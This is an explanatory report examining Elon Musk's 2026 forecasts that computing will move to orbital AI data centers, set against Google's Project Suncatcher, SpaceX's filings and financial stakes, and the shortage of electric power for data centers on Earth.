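# Elon Musk's September 2026 case for AI data centers in orbit

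## What Musk said in September 2026

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of linked satellites, that does computing in space. Elon Musk, who heads the rocket company SpaceX, plans a network of up to one million such satellites called Starmind. In late September 2026 he predicted that almost all of the world's computing will end up in orbit.

He made the prediction while sharing a video of Travis Beals, who leads Project Suncatcher, Google's research program on running its AI chips in clusters of satellites. Musk wrote that computing in orbit "will obviously round up to 100% of all compute" (computing capacity), according to Open Magazine's *AI Data Centres in Space* (2026). The article doesn't date the post, but the magazine last updated it at 9:18 a.m. Indian time on September 25, which was still the evening of September 24 in the United States. Musk therefore posted by then,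 probably within hours of an announcement Google made on September 24.

Beals was much more modest than Musk. According to Open Magazine, he said that one satellite could carry dozens of Google's chips, and that groups of satellites could eventually fly in linked clusters. His team had compared several orbits before choosing one that stays in sunlight almost all the time. Google presents the project as long-term research, with a first mission meant to find out what works and what breaks. When Google first described Suncatcher in November 2025, Beals wrote that space "may be the best place to scale AI compute", according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s Project Suncatcher*, whereas Musk said "obviously".

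His post gives no deadline, and its wording sets a very high threshold. Rounded to the nearest whole percent, a share becomes 100% once it reaches 99.5%, at which point orbit would hold about 199 times as much computing as the ground. Even rounding to the nearest ten percent would require a ratio of 19 to 1. Computing on the ground could keep growing, as long as computing in orbit grew far faster. But "all compute" also includes phones, laptops and car computers, which will stay where their users are.

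Beals has given an argument that would make some sense of "obviously". "The sun puts out almost all of the power in our solar system," he said, as quoted in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025) puts the Sun's output at more than 100 trillion times humanity's total electricity production. If computing keeps growing and keeps taking more energy, it will eventually have to move to where the energy is. But this is a reason to someday compute much farther from Earth than either company plans to go. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and satellites close to Earth fly through much the same narrow beam of light. The argument therefore lends less support to a constellation (a large set of satellites run as one system) that circles just above the atmosphere.

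### The remark about crowding

Musk has also dismissed the worry that so many satellites would crowd the space around Earth. Gary Bolyer, who writes on Substack as mealsnminutes, shared a video clip on November 28 in which Musk is asked whether a million satellites would crowd the sky. "Space is enormous. It's not going to get crowded," Musk replies, adding that the satellites are "so tiny that, next to earth, you can't even see them". Bolyer gave no date for the recording, so Musk may or may not have said this in September, and nothing connects it with his post about the Beals video.

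Musk made the same point on February 2, 2026, when he announced the merger of SpaceX with his AI company xAI. He wrote that the logical course was to move such resource-hungry work to a place with ample power and room. "I mean space is called 'space' for a reason," he added, according to *Elon Musk’s bold new plan to put AI in orbit* (2026). Satellites share bands of altitude near Earth, called shells, and cross one another's paths at several kilometers per second, so the room that matters is the room inside those shells. Each time, Musk instead compares small satellites with the vastness of space, which is accurate as a comparison of sizes but does not measure that room.

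### Google's launch on October 1

On September 24, Google announced that a prototype Suncatcher satellite would launch on October 1, carrying four of its AI chips on a one-year mission, as The News International's *Google's AI Satellite Prototype Launches on SpaceX October 1* (2026) reported. Planet, a San Francisco company that photographs the Earth from orbit, built the spacecraft. The same day, Beals (2026) described testing the hardware for space and designing a cooling system for the chips in *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space*.

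The satellite had a place on Transporter-18, a rideshare mission in which one SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket carried satellites for many customers. Musk promoted the idea of computing in orbit a week before SpaceX carried a competitor's experiment there, and Open Magazine mentioned both in one headline.

Google also buys computing from SpaceX, on a much larger scale. Under a June 2026 contract, it pays $920 million a month for access to about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026). The payments began in October and run until June 2029. SpaceX therefore sells Google both computing and launches while planning a constellation that would compete with Google's.

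Musk had been arguing publicly for computing in orbit since at least February. On August 31 he mocked people who "claim they're super smart" and call orbital AI impossible because of cooling. He wrote that they do not know how much heat a square meter of radiator can shed or how hot a chip can safely run. Benzinga's *SPCX CEO Elon Musk Mocks AI-in-Space Critics* (2026) reported the exchange, which began with a post by the investor Gavin Baker.

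The satellite launched on schedule from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, and Beals (2026) confirmed the launch the same day in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*. By October 30 the satellite had returned its first AI response, which Beals (2026) announced in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*. Google's November 2025 plan was to start with two prototypes by early 2027, so this flight was an extra, earlier step. A pair is still due to launch in 2027 to test the connection between satellites. Rojas reports that Beals called the October satellite "a very minimal test".

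### Data centers on the ground and in orbit

A data center on the ground is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Michigan Public's *Big tech's next move is to put data centers in space* (2026) describes a fairly ordinary one in Ashburn, Virginia, run by the company DataBank. It has 144,000 square feet of floor (about 13,400 square meters) and rows of black cabinets filled with processors. Outside technicians come in every day to install servers, upgrade chips and fix things. The building also depends on electricity, cooling and network connections, all of which a satellite has to provide for itself, with no technicians on hand.

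AI data centers differ from others mainly in their chips. An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, and running it takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many of these calculations at once. Engineers first developed GPUs for drawing images, and Nvidia is the best-known maker. A TPU, or Tensor Processing Unit, is Google's own chip for the same kind of work.

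The chips do two different jobs, training and inference. Training builds a model. Thousands of chips work on it together for weeks or months and constantly swap results, so one slow connection can hold up all the rest. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. The requests are largely independent, and a small group of chips can handle each one alone. Inference is much easier to move to orbit because a single satellite can do useful work if it has enough chips to hold the model. Training would require many satellites to work as one machine, and according to Michigan Public, signals between satellites take long enough, even at the speed of light, to slow the computing down.

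Engineers usually measure the size of a data center by the electric power it draws. A small electric heater uses about a kilowatt, a megawatt is a thousand kilowatts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. The International Space Station is the largest power plant in space today. Its solar panels cover around half a football field and produce about 100 kilowatts on average. Olivier de Weck, a professor of astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Michigan Public that this is roughly the output of one big car engine. The DataBank building draws 13 megawatts, 130 times what the station produces. A 100-megawatt data center in orbit would need 500 to 1,000 times the station's capacity, depending on the orbit. De Weck thinks this is feasible, though "certainly not in three years".

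The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centers to use nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by the end of the decade, an average of about 114 gigawatts. Grush and Arroyo (2026) report in *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite* that AI1, SpaceX's first satellite design for Starmind, would supply its chips with 120 to 150 kilowatts on average. The full constellation of a million satellites would therefore supply 120 to 150 gigawatts. If a watt supports about as much computing in orbit as on the ground, the constellation would hold a little more than half of the combined computing capacity, far short of a share that would round up to Musk's 100 percent.

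Both companies want to work in low Earth orbit, which extends to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground. A satellite there circles the planet in roughly an hour and a half to two hours. On most paths, it passes through Earth's shadow on every lap and needs batteries for that stretch. The dawn-dusk orbit runs close to the poles and follows the line between day and night, so the Sun is always to one side of the satellite's path and Earth almost never blocks the sunlight.

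Earth moves about one degree a day around the Sun, so a satellite whose orbital plane stayed fixed would slowly drift off that line. But Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the bulge's gravity rotates the orbit's plane. At the right altitude and tilt, the plane rotates by the same one degree a day, which is why engineers call such an orbit sun-synchronous.

A solar panel in the right orbit supplies steady power, which reduces the need for heavy batteries. It can be up to eight times as productive as one on Earth, according to Beals. Musk says five times, Fortune (2026) reported. A panel on the ground loses output to night, clouds and the air, so the ratio depends a good deal on how sunny the comparison site is.

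Musk describes an AI satellite as "essentially a lot of solar cells, a radiator, and laser links", as quoted by Grush and Arroyo. The solar cells power the chips. The radiator is a panel that sheds the chips' heat as infrared light, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry it away. The lasers, or optical links, pass data between satellites. Each AI1 would need more power than the International Space Station produces. Nobody has built anything like this at the size of a data center. Starcloud, a start-up that also wants to compute in orbit, launched its first spacecraft in the autumn of 2025 with an Nvidia H100 chip on board.

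### The three claims in Musk's case

Musk tends to combine arguments that can be true or false separately. One is that Earth is short of power for AI. "You're power constrained on Earth," he told an audience in March 2026, whereas in space "it's always sunny". A temporary shortage would only weakly support his case for orbit. Michigan Public reports that companies are already building their own gas turbines and investing in nuclear power. If those projects catch up with demand within a few years, the shortage will have delayed some data centers without forcing them into orbit.

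He also claims that computing will become cheaper in space. In February he expected this within about three years, according to Fortune, and in March he said it might take "only two or three years". Much of the disagreement is about timing. Will Marshall, the chief executive of Planet, which is building Google's satellites, calls orbital data centers "an idea whose time has come" but says the date when they become cheaper "is debatable". Brandon Lucia, who works on computers for satellites at Carnegie Mellon University, called Musk's timeline "an optimistic interpretation". Electricity is only one of a data center's costs, so free sunlight alone does not settle whether orbit is cheaper. Chips cost money wherever they run, and orbital data centers also have launch costs.

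Musk's remaining claim is that orbit has room for the satellites. However short of power Earth becomes and however cheap launches get, operators can run only as many satellites as can fly without colliding.

The second claim could hold even if the first is false, because cheap enough rockets could make orbit less expensive than the ground even if Earth had plenty of power. A real shortage on Earth would not be enough to make orbit the cheaper option, since expensive power on the ground may still cost less than a launch. The September prediction depends on both low cost and room, at a scale well beyond the million satellites that SpaceX has so far proposed.

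## Musk's forecasts and SpaceX's stake in them

Musk did not say in his September post when orbit would hold nearly all computing, but he has given dates for several narrower predictions. The earliest are due in late 2027, so none has failed or come true yet. The table counts each deadline from the month he made the prediction.

| When Musk spoke | What he predicted | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
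| Late 2025 | Space becomes the cheapest place for AI computing in two to three years | Late 2027 to late 2028 |
| January 2026 | AI in space is achievable in two to three years | January 2028 to January 2029 |
| February 2026 | Space becomes the most economical place for AI in 30 to 36 months | August 2028 to February 2029 |
| February 2026 | In five years, SpaceX launches more AI capacity each year than exists in total on Earth | February 2031 |
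| March 2026 | Computing becomes cheaper in space in two or three years | March 2028 to March 2029 |
| June 2026 | SpaceX reaches its target rate for building AI satellites | End of 2027 |
| October 2026 | Orbit gains more computing each month than the ground does, and a year later far more | 2028 and 2029 |

The cost forecast is the oldest. At Davos in January 2026, Musk called AI in space a "no-brainer" that was two to three years away, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. On February 5 he told two interviewers that it would take 36 months, "but probably closer to 30 months", as Ma (2026) reported in *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*. By March he was back to two or three years. The latest possible date therefore moved from late 2028 to March 2029, mostly because Musk kept repeating much the same interval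 as time passed. The slip is small so far, but it would become serious if he were still saying "two or three years" in 2028.

Outsiders will find it hard to check whether Musk is right about cost, because SpaceX may not publish what it pays to build and launch a satellite. The answer may also differ between inference and training. The best evidence that he is right may be companies with no stake in SpaceX renting chips in orbit for ordinary work because the price is lower.

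His October forecast is easier to test and much harder to meet. On October 31 he wrote that more computing would be added each month in orbit than on the ground in 2028, and far more in 2029, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *全球首富马斯克预言：2029 年太空 AI 算力将远超地面算力* (2026). The headline refers to total capacity, but even if orbit led in monthly additions, most computing would remain on the ground for some time because so much more would already be there.

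On October 20 Musk told investors that SpaceX alone could add about 10 gigawatts of AI computing on the ground in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026). At AI1's 120 to 150 kilowatts per satellite, matching that in orbit within a year would take about 67,000 to 83,000 satellites, or about 5,600 to 6,900 a month. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, had about 9,600 satellites in orbit in March 2026, nearly seven years after its first launch. The 10 gigawatts includes only what SpaceX itself would build on the ground, while Musk's forecast covers what all companies build there.

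In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1 to sell shares to the public, SpaceX said it expected to start deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028". On that schedule, orbit would have to overtake the ground within months of the first deployment for Musk's forecast to hold.

The February forecast for 2031 is even larger. SpaceX's stated goal is to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year. In the same filing, it cites an estimate by the research organization RAND that the world's data centers will need 235 gigawatts in 2030, 70 percent of it (about 165 gigawatts) for AI. By that estimate, SpaceX could reach its goal and Musk's forecast would still fail. The International Energy Agency projects about 114 gigawatts for all data centers, in which case 100 gigawatts a year might be enough. Musk had given the goal five years, but SpaceX told investors that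 the timeline for it "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

Some of his other claims are too vague to test. In February he said, "The only place you can really scale is space," and he argued the same in July. He has not said how much growth on Earth would prove him wrong, and his own company expects to add 10 gigawatts on the ground in a single year.

Musk made his loosest claim on November 8. Four days earlier, the podcast host Patrick O'Shaughnessy had repeated a story he had heard, in which someone asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what share of computing would operate in space, and Page supposedly answered "five nines", meaning 99.999 percent. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Backs Secondhand Page Claim as Google Tests Orbital AI* (2026), Musk wrote, "Larry Page has made many accurate predictions and this is one of them." Nobody has produced a statement from Page himself, and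 the story is undated.

Taken literally, five nines means 99,999 times as much computing in orbit as on the ground, about 500 times the ratio Musk's September post required. If computing on the ground stayed at 114 gigawatts, orbit would need 11.4 million gigawatts, which would take SpaceX 114,000 years to launch at 100 gigawatts a year. The remark may be about the very distant future, but it isn't relevant to any system SpaceX has proposed.

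### Starship as a precedent

All the large numbers depend on Starship, SpaceX's reusable rocket. SpaceX wrote in its filing that "AI compute satellites at scale need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling." In February, Musk had used nearly the same words to describe what would happen in 30 to 36 months. If the rocket is late, the satellites will be late, so the dates he has previously forecast for Starship are relevant.

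In September 2017, at a space congress in Adelaide, Musk presented an early version of the rocket and said he aimed to land two cargo ships on Mars in 2022, a date he called aspirational, and to send people in 2024. In June 2026 SpaceX still listed the transport of cargo and passengers to Mars among industries that "do not exist today".

In September 2019, at SpaceX's site in Texas, Musk said he wanted Starship to reach orbit in less than six months. The complete rocket first flew in April 2023, three years after that deadline. By June 2026, more than six years after the deadline, SpaceX had flown 12 test flights and was telling investors that it expected to begin delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of the year.

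A three-year slip would move the cost forecast from early 2029 to early 2032, and a six-year slip would move it to 2035. Two cases are too few to correct the forecast reliably, and both concern a new kind of rocket. SpaceX has a much better record with satellites. It launched its first Starlink satellites in 2019 and had the largest constellation in low Earth orbit within three years. It has also made reusing rockets routine, and by March 2026 it had flown a single Falcon 9 first stage 34 times. This history is a good reason to doubt the 2028 and 2029 dates, but not to conclude that SpaceX will never reach its goals.

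### What SpaceX gains

SpaceX's merger with xAI took effect on February 2, three days before Musk gave his 30-month forecast. In 2025 the AI business lost $6.4 billion from operations on revenue of $3.2 billion, while the connectivity business, mainly Starlink, earned $4.4 billion. AI also accounted for $12.7 billion of the combined company's $20.7 billion in capital spending.

Computing in orbit gives a rocket company a reason to own a computing business, and it would also increase demand for rockets. SpaceX estimates that adding 100 gigawatts of computing capacity each year would mean launching about a million metric tons annually, roughly 450 times what it launched in 2025.

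The idea also helped SpaceX sell shares. The company sought a valuation of $1.75 trillion, although it had lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.7 billion, as Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported. That valuation is about 94 times revenue, which makes sense only if the business becomes far larger. People briefed on the plans said Musk meant to use the offering to help pay for orbital data centers, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The shares began trading on June 12, and the sale raised about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

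Musk also has a personal stake. He held 85.1 percent of the votes before the offering, and his pay can rise if SpaceX builds data centers in space, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026).

SpaceX was much more cautious in its filings than Musk was in public. In a confidential draft filing that became public in April, the company warned that the orbital AI project "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). This general warning is weak evidence of what SpaceX's managers believe. US securities law requires companies to list their risks, and, as The Star notes, the list also helps to shield them from later lawsuits, so they have good reason to include even risks they think are small. The Next Web nevertheless treated the warning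 as a contradiction of Musk's "no-brainer" claim.

The June version's specific risks are more informative. Computers in orbit would be hard to repair or upgrade, so a broken part might permanently reduce capacity. SpaceX expects the satellites to wear out before the computers inside them, so it could end up discarding working chips. It would need far more AI chips than it can get today, and it admits that Terafab, its planned chip-making project with Tesla, may not succeed. It also does not usually insure its satellites or rockets.

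SpaceX also claims in the filing that it has "already solved the hardest part" of developing AI satellites. It is referring to its experience with Starlink, such as mass production, laser links and running a large fleet. This leaves out much of what would be new, such as cooling powerful AI chips in a vacuum. SpaceX promises less than Musk does on cost. It believes that orbital data centers "can eventually achieve a lower cost than terrestrial data centers over time", but it sets no date.

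### Google as customer and shareholder

SpaceX would profit from a move of data centers to orbit even if competitors' constellations were more successful than its own. It has launched more than 80 percent of all mass sent to orbit each year since 2023, so competitors in orbital computing would probably have to buy launches from it. Google has already done so for its Suncatcher prototype.

Google's $920-million-a-month contract for chips on the ground comes to about $30 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026), but Google isn't committed to paying all of it. SpaceX had until September 30 to provide the chips, plus a month's grace, after which Google could cancel or take fewer chips for a lower fee, Virginia Business reported. After December 31, either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors'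 *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026). If Google gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay for about six months, or $5.5 billion.

SpaceX has a similar contract with the AI company Anthropic, worth $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Together the two contracts would bring in $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025. They show that AI companies will pay a great deal for computing they can get soon, wherever it is. They also give SpaceX a strong reason to keep building on the ground, where it already has computing capacity to sell.

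Alphabet, Google's parent company, is SpaceX's largest institutional shareholder. On November 6 Google disclosed a holding of about 555 million shares, slightly more than before, according to IT之家's *谷歌高管哈里森辞去 SpaceX董事会职务* (2026). At the June offering's average price of about $134, those shares would be worth about $74 billion. Donald Harrison, a Google executive, left SpaceX's board on November 4 after more than ten years. Musk said Harrison's two roles involved too many conflicts of interest, and SpaceX said there had been no disagreement over how it runs its business.

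Musk's stake in SpaceX does not make his forecasts false. He seems to believe in the plan, since he would lose a fortune if SpaceX spent tens of billions of dollars on satellites that nobody wanted to use. His stake is a better reason to distrust his dates, because an early deadline can help to sell shares now, and Starship's long delays did not stop investors from putting $85.7 billion into the company. That money also makes SpaceX more likely to launch AI satellites whether or not they are cheaper than data centers on Earth, so a launch in 2028 would not by itself confirm his forecast about cost. Google's interest in orbital computing is only weak support for Musk, since Google owns SpaceX shares and will profit if investors come to agree with him.

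## The shortage of electric power on Earth

Musk's main reason for moving computing off Earth is that AI companies cannot get electricity fast enough. In the February interview, published as *Elon Musk*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that energy is only 10 to 15 percent of the cost of owning a data center, and asked why anyone would send expensive chips to a place where nobody can repair them. "The availability of energy is the issue," Musk answered. He said chip output was growing exponentially while electricity output outside China was nearly flat.

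On September 1, Musk told a G20 meeting in North Carolina that AI chips would be at least 15 gigawatts short of power in 2027, according to IANS's *Musk warns G20 of looming AI power crunch* (2026). He said production of AI chips was rising 40 to 50 percent a year, while available power outside China was rising only 10 to 20 percent. If chip production and available power started in balance and each grew at the midpoint of its range, a fifth of new chips would lack power after one year and half after three.

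Musk probably meant a shortage of power for data centers, whose electricity use rose 17 percent in 2025, according to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). He cannot have meant all electricity. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that world demand will grow by 3.6 percent in 2026 and 3.8 percent in 2027.

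Three days before the speech, Musk posted that about 15 gigawatts of AI computing made in 2027 "cannot be turned on in 2027", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026). He called the figure a consensus estimate but didn't say whose. A shortage of power may not account for all of it. Musk added that turning the computing on was harder than just finding power, because builders also need transformers, wiring, chillers and networking. Some delay is also normal. If factories made 45 gigawatts' worth of chips a year and installation took four months, 15 gigawatts would be waiting at the end of December even without a shortage.

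### How much electricity data centers use

According to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, the IEA expects the world's data centers to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of all electricity and almost double the 485 they used in 2025. Growth at a constant yearly rate would bring their use to about 555 terawatt-hours in 2026, an average of 63 gigawatts.

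Data centers use about 5 percent of US electricity, or roughly 25 gigawatts on average, and more than 25 percent of Virginia's. Both percentages come from the Electric Power Research Institute, as reported by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *马斯克预警AI行业电力缺口* (2026). The institute thinks US data center demand could triple by 2035.

Other forecasts are hard to reconcile. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) cites a range for 2028 from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *The Gigawatt Bottleneck* (Data Center Frontier, 2026) gives a forecast by Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells to data centers. 虎嗅网 reports official Chinese guidance for 2030. The highest figures come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows individual construction sites. Its *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how much capacity US builders will add each year.

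| Forecaster | What it measures | Earlier figure | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World, average use | 55 GW in 2025 | 108 GW in 2030 |
| Berkeley Lab | US, average use | 20 GW in 2023 | 37 to 66 GW in 2028 |
| China's energy administration | China, average use | – | 91 GW in 2030 |
| Bloom Energy | US, total capacity | 80 GW in 2025 | 150 GW in 2028 |
| SemiAnalysis | US, capacity added that year | 21 GW in 2026 | 84 GW in 2030 |

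Part of the disagreement comes from comparing electricity use with capacity, since data centers rarely draw all the power they could. Turyshev calculates that if they averaged half their maximum draw, Berkeley Lab's high figure would correspond to about 132 gigawatts of capacity, not far below Bloom's 150.

But much of the disagreement is real. If China's data centers used 91 gigawatts in 2030 and the IEA's world forecast were right, data centers in all other countries together would use only 17 gigawatts, less than those in the US used in 2023. SemiAnalysis expects the US to build 84 gigawatts of capacity in 2030. At half load, that capacity would use about four-fifths of the power that the IEA expects data centers worldwide to add over five years.

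The IEA's low number already allows for a shortage, so it is not evidence against one. In *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the agency says that bottlenecks in energy and technology supply are limiting growth in its outlook to 2030. According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it sees room for faster growth after that, as companies invest in removing the bottlenecks. The agency is also uncertain about 2035, for which its 2025 scenarios ranged from 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours, more than a factor of two.

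### From the power plant to the data center

A new data center needs a plant to generate its power, lines to carry it and permission to connect. Getting several of these now takes much longer than building the data center. Most of the waiting times below come from SemiAnalysis, including its September study of power plants at data centers, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). The transmission figure comes from *美国正在遭遇历史级别的用电荒，马斯克都自己造发电厂了，但这也是巨大的机会* by the Chinese commentator 老郑说AI前瞻 (2026).

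| Step | Wait in the US | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine | 3 to 4 years, once about 18 months | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Power plant transformer | 3 to 4 years, once about 18 months | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Efficient gas plant, planning to operation | 4 to 6 years in some regions | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Transmission line | Often 10 years | 老郑说AI前瞻 |
| Utility's study of a new connection | About 1 year | Musk, to Patel |
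| Air permit for generators on site | A year or more, even in the fastest states | Holbrook and colleagues |

Gas is the main source of new US power that can run at any hour, but companies will add less than 10 gigawatts of gas plants to the grid in each of 2026 and 2027, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Musk blames a shortage of turbines, which he says are sold out through 2030. He told Patel that only three companies in the world cast the turbines' blades and vanes, and that a buyer can get everything else 12 to 18 months sooner. He now plans to make the blades and vanes himself.

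A finished power plant still needs transmission lines to deliver its electricity. Early in 2026, grid operators in Texas, the mid-Atlantic and the Midwest won approval for $75 billion of transmission projects, 虎嗅网 reports. The projects center on 765-kilovolt lines, which carry large amounts of power over long distances, and would expand the US network of such lines to 10,000 miles, four times its present length.

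Before connecting a large customer, a utility checks whether the grid could still serve everyone at the busiest hour with some power plants offline. PJM, which runs the grid from the mid-Atlantic to Chicago, aims for a 20 percent reserve. Its auction for 2027–28 secured only 14.4 percent, leaving it about 6.5 gigawatts short. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect spare capacity across the country to run out by 2027. They describe utilities that promise a data center 500 megawatts for 2027 and later delay it to 2029, often without paying a penalty.

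New power plants also wait to connect to the grid, and many never get built. Since 2020, developers in PJM's region have abandoned about 24 gigawatts of projects that already had signed connection agreements, mostly because they could not get permits, equipment or financing.

Permit rules can determine where a company builds a power plant. A US plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year at full capacity faces a full review, which can add years to the project. Musk's AI company built its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the state line, and put the power plant on the Mississippi side. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to a year without an air permit by treating them as "temporary" equipment. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines. Opponents are challenging the earlier exemption in federal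 court.

Most Americans oppose more data centers in their area, mainly because of electricity bills and noise, according to polls cited by 董 in *G20峰会上，科技大佬盯上AI基建“电力”和“人力”瓶颈！* The research group Data Center Watch counted about $130 billion of US projects that were blocked or delayed in a single quarter. JPMorgan reported that construction had not started on more than 60 percent of the data centers due in 2027.

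That last figure sounds worse than it is, because construction can be very quick. SpaceX finished one building in Memphis in about five months, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Dylan Patel, 2026). SemiAnalysis said in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity is Canceled* that its forecast for the big cloud companies' own data centers at the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1 percent in six months.

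Cooling can worsen the power shortage. Many data centers cool by evaporating water, which is hard to justify in dry regions. Sealed systems with large chillers use much less water but more electricity. Musk told Patel that cooling on the hottest days in Memphis adds 40 percent to the power a site needs, and that spare generators for maintenance add another 20 to 25 percent. Including networking and other equipment, he estimates that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need about a gigawatt of generation, or 3 kilowatts each.

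### Solar farms on land

Patel asked Musk why, if sunlight is so plentiful, it could not be collected on the ground. By Patel's arithmetic, a solar panel on land produces about a quarter of its maximum output on average, so a terawatt of steady power would take four terawatts of panels, covering about 1 percent of US land. At the same ratio, a one-gigawatt data center would need about 90 square kilometers, a square less than 10 kilometers on a side.

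Musk replied that nobody could get the permits to cover Nevada in panels. He also said that US tariffs on imported panels are several hundred percent, that domestic factories make very few panels, and that solar power on the ground needs batteries at night. He agreed that Colossus would have been much easier to run on solar power without the tariffs.

Tariffs and permits are political obstacles that a government can remove. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise calls flat electricity output "a policy choice" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. To increase the supply of panels, Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX each aim to make 100 gigawatts of solar cells a year. On the ground, 100 gigawatts of panels would supply about 25 gigawatts of steady power.

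His point about storage is much stronger. US companies are adding more than 20 gigawatts of solar panels and more than 20 gigawatts of batteries a year. But grid planners count only power they can rely on in the most difficult hours. All the solar farms in a region produce at roughly the same time of day, so each new one helps less after sunset. Four-hour batteries can cover short evening shortages but not longer ones. For this reason, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the whole US grid gains only about 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year from all sources.

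A data center's owner could instead buy enough batteries for it, but would need a great many. SpaceX is installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours at Colossus 2, which may soon have the largest battery installation in the world. Those batteries would run a one-gigawatt data center for just under six hours, less than half of a winter night. Gas generators could cover the rest of the night, but the owner would then need enough of them for the full load and would again have to wait for equipment.

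### Ways around the grid

Most companies that need power quickly now build their own gas plants "behind the meter", on the customer's side of the grid connection or with no connection at all. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders for such plants at AI data centers, including about 20 gigawatts ordered in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 gas engines to run 1.4 gigawatts of computing without grid power.

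Those engines are a good answer to Musk's argument about turbines, because the part of a piston engine that generates power has no turbine blades to wait for. Fuel cells don't need turbine blades either. In a year, the number of manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centers rose from 12 to 22. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that getting around the big turbine makers "proved far easier than many had feared". AI companies can also afford to pay extra for speed. SemiAnalysis estimates that a leading AI company can earn back the price of a gas plant in about 20 days of sales.

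However, most of this equipment is not running yet. Holbrook and colleagues expect only about 3 gigawatts of US computing to have its own power by the end of 2026. Late permits and pipelines have already forced some projects to change plans. Mark Zuckerberg also says Meta cannot find enough skilled workers to build its data centers.

SpaceX built its own power plants before almost anyone else. According to 董, Musk told the G20 that this is why Google and Anthropic rent its computing. If he is right, power is scarce, but a company can get around the shortage by building power plants on Earth.

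Most new nuclear power will come after this decade. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed nuclear deals by early 2025, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), and Meta has since signed with four companies. Restarting a closed reactor can help sooner, but the US government's goal for large new reactors is only to have ten under construction by 2030.

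Companies can also build data centers abroad. Musk invited other countries to "construct a lot of power" and offer it to AI companies, but some of them are also short of power. Britain's 140 proposed data centers could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

Data centers can also use less power when the grid is strained. Grids run short in relatively few hours of the year, so a data center that can cut its use in those hours requires fewer new power plants. Texas now requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to let the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency, according to *Power and grid*, an unsigned online guide. AI companies may tolerate interruptions better than earlier customers did. Meta designs many of its AI data centers to run only 99 percent of the time, which allows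 about 88 hours a year without power. However, SemiAnalysis expects on-site generators to matter more than flexible use.

### Whether orbit could help in time

Despite these obstacles, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast in June that US builders would add a record 21 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2026. SpaceX had 3.6 gigawatts under construction on the ground by early November and had raised its 2027 target to about 13 gigawatts, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

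The shortage therefore looks like a delay of some years rather than a physical limit. The IEA expects world electricity demand to grow in 2026 alone by the equivalent of about 118 gigawatts of average power, nearly eight times Musk's 15-gigawatt gap. China's output is rising quickly, as Musk himself says, so countries can build power much faster than the United States has lately. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* puts the worst of the US shortage in 2028 and 2029, when supply begins to catch up. The shortage could last well into the 2030s if demand grows as fast as SemiAnalysis expects, but even then more generation would relieve it.

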